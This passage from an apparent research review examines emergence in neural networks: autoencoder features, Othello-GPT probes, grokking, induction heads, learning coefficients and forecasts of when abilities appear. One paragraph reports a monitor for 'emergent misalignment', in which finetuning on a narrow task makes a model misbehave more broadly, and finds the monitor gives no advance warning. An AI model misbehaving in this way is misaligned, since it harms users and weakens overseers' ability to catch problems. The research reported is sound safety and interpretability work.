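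Networks can also differ by a rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one model's activity did worse on another's than predicting the average. After McCann rotated the second model's activity, using a single batch of data to find the rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as it had on the first model. McCann is an independent researcher who tested only small models, so the result needs replication. He also found that three of the four numerical thresholds he had fixed before the analysis were certain to be met when applied within one network, because the prediction and the measurement were the same by construction.

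Autoencoders also find describable features in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to identify the tokens that activated it. In the largest model, the scores on this task overlapped for trained and random weights. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token fresh random numbers, scores fell nearly to chance, so the features in the random networks reflected real regularities in the text. But these regularities were mostly simple, such as the presence of a single token. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and a measure of this range separated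 trained from random networks where the standard score did not.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the autoencoder itself. They kept the language model trained but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its features close to random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. In another experiment, the researchers built artificial activity out of 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activity well from the wrong features. The fourth type recovered 43%.

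### Testing whether the network uses a structure

Barez and colleagues also recommend testing single features for necessity and sufficiency, and checking that changing a feature affects only the concept it is supposed to represent. According to Lee and colleagues, many proposed features fall short because intervening on them changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one.

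An intervention can also mislead when a network has a backup. *The Dead Salmons* describes a network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher could conclude that A is the mechanism or that B is, and both accounts would reproduce the network's output. The accounts are equally simple, so the researcher can't choose between them by picking the simpler one. But if the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the account that includes only B. Setting B to 1 instead contradicts the account that includes only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the backups.

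### Finding a board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, already mentioned in the sceptical argument, is the best-known test case for these requirements. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was only a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, it almost never predicted an illegal move.

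Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Non-linear probes got fewer than 2% wrong, compared with about 26% when the network had random weights. The non-linear result therefore passes the comparison with a random network, but one could still object that the probe, rather than the network, had worked out the board from the moves.

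Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg answered much of that objection later in 2023. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were about 99% accurate in the later layers. The network predicts moves for both sides, so one rule about "mine" and "theirs" can work for both colours. Nanda and colleagues chose the new labels after linear probes had failed with the old ones, and sceptics worry about this kind of freedom. However, they moved to a simpler, less flexible probe, and the new labels had consequences they could test. A control task could strengthen the case. For example, one could train the same probe to predict whether the number of moves so far in a square's row is odd, which follows from the game record but does not help in playing.

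Li and colleagues intervened by altering the network's activity until their probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have been recalling a game from its training. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar results just by adding or subtracting the direction that their linear probe had found.

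Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible example of emergence through compression, but call the evidence that the board representation is responsible for the legal moves weak. This seems too harsh, given how closely the altered predictions followed the rules. But the network may not normally rely on the coordinates that can be used to change its output, as the false carrying variable in Llama 3.1 showed. A more direct test would be to erase the board representation and check whether the network starts to make illegal moves.

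The evidence on recurrence is more limited. Li and colleagues also trained a network on tournament games, and their non-linear probes misclassified about one square in ten in that network. This error rate is much lower than for a randomly initialized network but much higher than for the network trained on random games.

### The "bag of heuristics" objection

In a 2024 post called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the network computes the board. They found that many neurons seemed to follow separate rules, each about a small part of the board. A programmer would instead write one procedure that looks outward from the new disc in all eight directions and flips any discs it traps. One of the network's rules might mark a disc as the opponent's whenever someone has just played on a particular square and two particular neighbouring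 squares are occupied. Such rules can be wrong in some positions, but many of them together give the right board nearly every time.

This objection doesn't undermine the evidence from probes and interventions. The group was describing how the network produces its board representation, not denying that it has one. A complicated process can produce a simple representation. With three possible contents for each of 64 squares, a board takes at most about 101 bits to specify, whereas each layer of the network holds 512 numbers for every move. If the later layers use only the board representation, the remaining detail makes no further difference to the choice of move, however many rules produced that representation.

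That last condition is testable. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The network's activity will differ because the histories differ, but its predictions should be the same. One could also take the part of the activity that does not encode the board, copy it from one game to the other, and check that the predicted moves stay the same.

### Does the network behave as the board implies?

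Keyon Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into tests of behaviour in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They checked whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. An Othello network trained on random games did well, but one trained on tournament games did badly even though most of its moves were legal.

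The two kinds of score also differed widely when Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible, but the street maps implied by their answers contained roads that do not exist. At a detour rate of only 1%, one model's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. Krakauer and colleagues conclude from this work that accurate next-token prediction is a fragile sign of an accurate world model.

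In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested how a model behaves on tasks it was not trained for. They took a trained model, briefly trained it further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depended only on the underlying state, and observed how it generalised. A model that organises its knowledge by state should treat two inputs alike if they share a state. One transformer accurately predicted the orbits of simulated planets. When the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law unlike Newton's, and the law changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

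The Othello models in this study tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. When such a model reconstructed a board incorrectly, the legal moves on the incorrect board were often still right. This counts against the simplest reading of the probe results, that the network understands a game through its board as a person would. But a network that plays whole games legally must keep track of more than the list of legal moves, because two boards with the same legal moves can have different ones after the next disc. The list is therefore not closed, in the sense used earlier for coarse-grainings. The extra training also altered the network, so the test may show what the network learns most easily rather than which variables it was using before.

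### How short must the description be?

Experiments could settle most of these disagreements. They could show whether erasing the board representation ruins the model's legal-move predictions, whether the rest of the model's activity affects those predictions once the board representation is held fixed, and whether the local rules fail on the boards where we would expect them to. An advocate of emergence in Othello-GPT who predicted these results in advance would be making a falsifiable claim.

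The remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Suppose everyone agreed that the network maintains a board of 64 squares, that its later layers use nothing else, and that it updates the board with a thousand local rules. Someone who requires only a compact set of variables would call the ability emergent, but someone who also requires a compact account of how those variables change would not, since a thousand rules is closer to a list of special cases than to a theory. Krakauer and colleagues don't say how compressed a model of the board would have to be. Researchers could agree on a limit, for instance that the variables and their rules together must take up less than a hundredth of the space of the weights they replace. This limit would be a convention, and researchers would have to set it before counting the rules.

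### Searching with and without labels

Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello and searched for a representation of the board. Researchers who use probes and alignment maps usually know what they are looking for in this way. Barez and colleagues recommend such supervised methods when the concept is already known, and sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery. A labelled search is prone to finding what the researcher hoped for, so it needs comparisons with random networks and control tasks. It can also miss a structure because the labels are slightly wrong, as "black" and "white" were in the Othello study. A search without labels avoids both problems at first, but a person or another model must still decide afterwards what each feature means, and the autoencoder might have divided the activity differently with another seed.

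The internal-structure definition allows a search with labels. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if certain variables formed in the network and produce the ability. A researcher can guess those variables in advance, for example from the rules of a game, as long as the guess could turn out to be wrong. Showing that an ability is not emergent is harder, because a failed labelled search rules out only the variables on its list, and the network may use others that nobody has thought of.

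Unlike Othello, most abilities of language models also have no rulebook. Nobody knows what would correspond to the board in persuading someone or planning research. For such abilities, a search without labels may be the only way to find a first candidate representation. That candidate then has to pass the same tests as any other guess, on data and networks the search did not use.

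## Whether internal structure forms before the ability appears

A checkpoint that contains the structure but still fails the task would show that "the network has formed a representation" does not mean the same thing as "the model can do the task". Researchers have looked for precursors, which are structures that form before the model shows the ability they support. Timing alone does not show that a structure matters, because many things change early in training. Some studies therefore also interfere with the structure while it forms and observe what happens to the ability.

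### Hidden progress in modular addition

The best-understood case is grokking, or delayed generalisation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right, but few of the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

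Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. The network turns each number into a position of the clock's hand and adds two numbers by adding their angles, so passing the top of the dial takes care of starting again at 0. More exactly, it represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. Later layers combine two numbers using the identity

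cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

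Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss by 70%. In an experiment more directly relevant to the internal-structure definition, Nanda and colleagues reduced the activity of 512 neurons to ten numbers, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the loss halved. The discarded detail wasn't useful, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by screening off.

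Nanda and colleagues computed two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the behaviour does, at earlier stages of training to find out when this mechanism formed. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed from its outputs. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so a rising excluded loss suggests that the network has begun to rely on the five.

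| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The mechanism grew for 8,000 epochs while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. That loss dropped during the cleanup phase, as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, removed the memorised answers.

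However, Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could not have computed either loss during training. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. The two losses are also less direct measures of internal structure than they sound, because anyone who knows which frequencies to keep can calculate them from the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, a measure that doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. It rose sharply only during cleanup, so it would have given little warning.

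A measure derived from one trained network may not work for another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that small transformers used between three and eight frequencies for modular addition, and that other training settings led to different circuits. For modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found networks using all the frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong kind of frequency. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's embeddings again use only a few frequencies. Applying the addition measure unchanged to multiplication would have missed this pattern. But mathematicians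 knew about these exponents long before such networks existed, so someone could have proposed the right measure in advance.

Nanda and colleagues also found that networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Removing regularisation affects the whole network, so this result provides little evidence about the addition mechanism in particular. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that weight decay matters because a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit that achieves the same result with smaller weights. Barez and colleagues credit this theory with two successful predictions. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. The other is "semi-grokking", in which the late generalisation is only partial.

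*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the known mechanism to design networks with less freedom to memorise, which should let them skip the long memorisation phase. Such predictions concern new training runs and could turn out to be wrong. But Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to ordinary language models, which train on far more data and repeat it far less often.

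### Grammar in masked language models

A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained masked models with BERT's design and tracked their attention heads during training. An attention head is a component that determines, for each word, how much information to take from every other word. In fully trained BERT models, some heads specialise in words that depend on each other grammatically, such as the two words in "ugly nests".

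Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how often the word an attention head weighted most was the current word's grammatical parent. They used the best head for each type of grammatical relation. The match rate jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Later in the same drop, the models' scores jumped on BLiMP, which tests grammar with pairs of sentences. For example, a model should find "These patients do respect themselves" more probable than the same sentence with "himself". Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones.

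They then added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. Guessing would give a BLiMP score of 50%.

| Change to training | Loss after 100,000 steps | BLiMP after 100,000 steps | BLiMP after 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |
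| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |

With a permanent penalty, the models showed neither jump clearly and ended up worse at grammar. This suggests that the structure matters during learning, which removing heads from a finished model could not have shown. A short penalty made the structure form earlier and more strongly, while longer ones delayed and weakened it.

The structure does not fully explain grammatical ability. Models permanently penalized for it still scored well above 50%, so they must handle some of the grammar in other ways. Rewarding the structure did not clearly change grammar scores and made the models' general predictions worse. Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with grammar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure may only need to reach a threshold. They also concede that the penalty could have affected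 something closely related to the structure they measured, such as the use of any information from neighbouring words, grammatical or not.

The measure came from a 2019 study of finished BERT models, so Chen and colleagues did not invent it to fit their own runs. But their way of dating a jump needs hindsight. For each step t, they compare the change in a measure f over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps:

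[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They place the jump where this difference is largest. In one example they give, Δ is 5,000 steps, so nobody can date the jump until at least 5,000 steps later, when the grammar scores may already have risen.

### The two-head circuit for repeated text

Suppose a language model is given the tokens A B C A B. An induction circuit predicts C because C followed B earlier. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries the information that B came before it. At the final B, the head in the later layer, called an induction head, puts most of its attention weight on positions that follow an earlier B. It therefore takes its information from C and raises C's probability.

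Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head on how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, improved in the same window. They measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. After this change, the models typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times before.

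The circuit and the ability appeared together, so the structure did not form first in this case. But a specific error is further evidence that the two are connected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". During the window, models became worse at predicting this "Potter" because they now predicted another "Dursley". An induction circuit explains this error, while a general improvement in prediction would not.

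Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and gives more weight where they match. In the "smeared key" version, each head could mix neighbouring keys:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 during training. The key at the position of C can then include information about B without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads produce most in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models acquire it, which they normally do not, and they did. It might also let deeper models acquire it sooner, which happened too.

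Olsson and colleagues considered another explanation, that models learn to combine layers in general during this window and induction heads are only one result. The experiment on one-layer models counts against this, since those models have only one attention layer and so cannot combine several. The evidence is weaker for large models, which the team observed at only about 15 points in training and did not test with ablations. As for hindsight, the team knew the circuit from earlier work on fully trained two-layer models and then tracked it in many others. Other researchers have since tried to forecast when the circuit forms.

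The change can be sharp even if each head changes gradually. Barez and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues (2024) found many heads developing induction-like behaviour gradually in controlled experiments. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their total produced the sudden change. For example, suppose ten heads each add to the score of the right token, and 50,000 other tokens all score 0. As each head's contribution grows from 0.5 to 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the right token a probability of 0.3%, 6%, 54% and 96%.

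This finding is consistent with the definition by Krakauer and colleagues, which does not require a discontinuity. But it makes the claim that "the structure formed first" less definite. If ten heads grow steadily, someone who counts a head as formed at a contribution of 0.5 will date the structure well before the ability, while someone who uses 1.1 will date both to the same time. The choice of threshold, which caused problems for benchmark scores, therefore also affects the dating of internal structure.

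### A measure that needs no known mechanism

The measures described so far require a researcher to know what to look for. The local learning coefficient does not. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

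V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is another geometric quantity. In the simplest cases m is 1, and the logarithm drops out.

For a network with a single weight w and loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A network with a higher coefficient λ therefore needs more precise weights to keep its loss low, and in this sense it is more complex.

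Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a real network, so researchers move the weights randomly around their current values and see how much worse the network gets:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss after the moves − current loss)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the random moves favour low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage, and longer common phrases in the second. The heads that copy information about the previous token formed in the third stage. Induction heads formed in the fourth, and in-context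 learning improved in the same stage. The early half of the induction circuit therefore formed before the ability, at least in this small model. Runs with other seeds showed similar stages.

The coefficient is a general measure, so Hoogland and colleagues did not have to derive it from the finished mechanism. But a change in it shows that the network's complexity has changed, not what the network is learning to do. They found the stage boundaries on a smoothed curve of the training run, then searched each stage for changes in structure and behaviour that might correspond to it. They did not intervene on the coefficient to see whether development would change. Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the coefficient "largely retrospective" and say that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance.

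According to Barez and colleagues, George Wang and colleagues later estimated versions of the coefficient for individual attention heads, without specifying in advance what types of head to expect. This helped them find a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences that may contain gaps. So far, researchers have tried this method only on toy models.

### Learning to recall before knowing any facts

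More recent work on factual recall provides a clearer case of structure forming before behaviour changes. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about individuals, and it later began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

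Earlier studies described how trained models recall facts about people. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name, middle layers retrieve what the network has stored about that person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed, such as a birthplace. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that these attention circuits form during the plateau. Without them, errors in predicting the attribute would lead to few useful corrections at the position of the name, so the network would learn facts slowly.

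If this is right, a new model should learn faster when it uses the attention patterns of a model that has already formed the circuits. Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model and trained another from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint. The later in the plateau they took the patterns, the faster the new model learned. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the network was then attending to the type of attribute and too little to the name.

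This is good evidence against the complaint that "structure" is just another name for ability. Two checkpoints on the plateau perform equally well, and neither has learned anything about individual people, yet the later one's attention patterns are more useful to a new model. The checkpoints therefore differ in a way that affects learning but does not yet show in their task scores.

The experiment does not establish emergence in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. An attention pattern has many numbers, and nobody has shown that a few summary variables screen off the rest. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing attention patterns shows that some attention circuit forms, not necessarily the one they had in mind. They support their interpretation with the finding that attention to names increased throughout the plateau. Even so, the circuit helps the network learn and retrieve facts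 but does not contain them.

### Tracing a finished mechanism backwards

Sceptics can reply that researchers in these studies knew the answer before they started looking. Barez and colleagues largely agree about the evidence, concluding that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. Typically, researchers analyse the mechanism in a finished model, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to saved checkpoints.

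This procedure is prone to selection bias. Some of a network's many internal quantities will rise by chance before any given jump in ability. Researchers also tend to begin with models that acquired the ability, so they seldom learn how often a structure forms and no ability follows. Suppose the same structure forms in 100 training runs but only 20 of them develop the ability. Someone who studied only those 20 would find the structure every time and might mistake it for a reliable sign that the ability will appear.

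The finished mechanism may also differ from the one that first produced the ability. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the components carrying out an algorithm changed during training, and in which some induction heads turned into another type of head that became the main mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt. A researcher who traces the final mechanism backwards could then wrongly conclude that the ability came before its cause.

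Experiments that intervene on training partly answer this objection. Giving a new model the attention patterns from the plateau removed its plateau, which should not have happened if those patterns had merely happened to change early. The smeared-key experiment gave one-layer models an ability they otherwise lacked, and penalising grammatical attention prevented a clear jump in grammatical ability. These results support the claim that the structures, or something closely tied to them, help cause the abilities. This claim goes beyond the observation that a model can do the task, even if researchers found the structure by studying a finished model.

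The interventions do not show that anyone could have named the structures beforehand. Chen, Olsson and Zucchet and their colleagues all took their hypotheses from earlier studies of models that already had the structure. They could apply this knowledge to new training runs, but researchers have no finished mechanism to study for an ability that no model has yet shown. Before researchers found induction heads in a two-layer model, nobody watching a larger model train would have had much reason to test its heads on repeated random tokens.

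## Whether internal signs have predicted an ability in advance

Researchers who know the mechanism behind an ability can watch for it in new training runs and predict when the ability will appear. Such a prediction can fail, so it tests the link between structure and ability better than searching old checkpoints does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports the most direct attempt so far and complains that earlier work on warning signals never scored them as forecasts.

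### What a forecast has to fix beforehand

A forecast can be scored only if, before the test runs exist, the forecaster has specified the event, an alarm rule and the interval in which the event should occur. Under Howe's rules, the forecaster sees a run's log only up to the current step and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and raising no alarm before an event counts as a miss.

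The event being predicted has to be a fixed level of performance. Howe at first used half of each run's maximum, which is unknown until the run ends, and a single late outlier spoiled that definition in one of the models.

The test also needs runs in which the ability never appears. An alarm that went off at step 100 of every run would never miss an event and would give plenty of warning, but it would be worthless because it would also go off in runs without the ability. The false-alarm rate is the share of those runs in which the alarm goes off. A run that merely stopped too early makes a poor test case, because the ability might have appeared soon after, so Howe also built runs in which the ability could not form at all.

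The correlation between alarm times and event times doesn't measure lead time or false alarms. Suppose an ability appears at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 in three runs. Alarms at steps 4,990, 5,990 and 6,990 correlate perfectly with the events and give ten steps of warning. Alarms 1,000 steps before each event correlate just as well. The calculation also excludes runs where the ability never appears, so the correlation stays perfect even if the alarm sounds in all of them.

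*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. In 24 held-out runs, the monitor raised an alarm and misbehaviour passed a 6% threshold. The alarm came first in four of these runs, at the same step in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero. Developers can use a monitor like this to detect that something has gone wrong, but not to forecast it.

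### Forecasts from the training settings

An internal signal also has to beat whatever people can predict without looking inside. For induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, that is already a good deal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of passages a model sees per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in a passage). They found that the heads begin to form after roughly

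updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, this comes to about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times, which may make the equation look better than it is. For this comparison they measured time in tokens, which equals the number of updates multiplied by B and C. Predicted and observed times therefore both contain B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so the correlation would have been high even if the equation had been mediocre at predicting updates. They also seem to have calculated the correlation on the runs they used to fit the equation. More convincingly, they repeated six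 of the settings with two more seeds and got similar times.

The researchers could also predict whether the heads would form at all. They trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared in a passage and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. The heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more. The researchers measured the models' internals only to establish when the heads had formed.

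However, the equation gives only one number for any given settings, so it can't be used to predict which of two runs with the same settings will develop the heads first.

### Chance differences between runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They gave the models single prompts, including one they could complete by copying from earlier in the text, and recorded the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable. That checkpoint varied widely from seed to seed. Larger models learned the copying task earlier on average. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

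The choice of random seed also affects the behavioural definition of emergence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into a high group and a low group, with little in between. Depending on the seeds chosen, a plot of performance against model size could show a smooth curve or a sudden jump. A chart with one model per size may therefore show a jump only because the larger model had a lucky seed.

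*PolyPythias* (2025), the project that produced most of these extra Pythia runs, concludes that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The two findings are compatible because *PolyPythias* examined overall benchmark performance, representations and parameters. An average over many questions can be steady across seeds even if the point in training at which a model masters any one question varies.

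Baherwani and colleagues also looked for a cause by patching attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint before it. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint evidently lacked little except the right attention patterns. But they had chosen those heads by their effect on the same prompt, which required the later checkpoint. The patterns and the ability also appeared between the same two checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The result is good evidence about what held the models back, but it couldn't have been used to predict the ability.

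"Randomly" in the paper's title means that a model's size and settings do not determine when the ability appears. The timing could still be predictable once training has started, if something inside the network changes early enough.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe tested this possibility on induction by training 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some stretches repeat. The distance between repetitions varied, so a network could not succeed by always copying from a fixed number of tokens back. The event to be predicted was a gain from copying of at least 2 nats (about a 7.4-fold gain in probability) at two consecutive checks. The alarm went off when the first layer's score for a previous-token head, the early half of the induction circuit, reached 0.10.

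The event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before it in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the steps leading up to the event. The rank correlation between alarm and event times, which compares only the order of the runs, was 0.977.

Howe compared this internal signal with an alarm based on the training loss, and gave the loss alarm an unfair advantage by choosing its threshold after seeing the results. The loss alarm also reached a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. Copying lowers the loss, so a falling loss mostly shows that copying has begun. Howe had registered the rank correlation as the measure for comparing the two signals. The internal signal did not beat the loss alarm on that measure, and Howe reports this as a failure of the paper's own plan.

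A third signal, the slight improvement in copying that precedes the jump, had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump. Early behaviour therefore did not help predict when the jump would happen in these runs.

Howe turned the alarms into intervals, using the errors on 15 of the seeds to set the width needed to catch 90% of events. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and caught the event in all 15 of the other runs. A constant forecast of step 6,525, the middle of the observed range, would have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

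Howe then froze the rule and trained new networks under conditions it had never met.

| Test | What was new | Forecast interval | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | About 300 steps wide | 15 of 15 |
| Blind test of a new network | Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Blind test of a new language | Different rules for which token follows which | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
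| Blind test of a new learning rate | Size of the training steps | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last row has a different interval because Howe had meanwhile broken the earlier rule. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so "975 steps later" works only if training proceeds at roughly the original speed. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm came at about 84% of the time to the event, whatever the speed. This gives the multiplicative rule

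event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe found this pattern after the fact, then fixed the interval and tested it on new runs. This test was easier to pass than the earlier ones because, for an alarm at step 5,000, the multiplicative rule allows any event from step 5,550 to step 6,800, a span of 1,250 steps instead of 300. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a rule that is right only 55% of the time (the one-sided 95% lower bound). The five observed ratios lay between 1.16 and 1.23, which is encouraging, but nobody knows why the fraction should be 84%.

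The order of events also holds in larger models that Howe did not train. After about 1.07 billion tokens, the Pythia models had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. By the next public checkpoint, they could. Two generations of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order. These models can't test forecasts for single runs. Howe says that public collections have one run per configuration, which overlooks the ten seeds per size in *PolyPythias*. Even those extra seeds would not show which run developed induction first, because Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, the interval in which induction appears.

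### The same head without the ability

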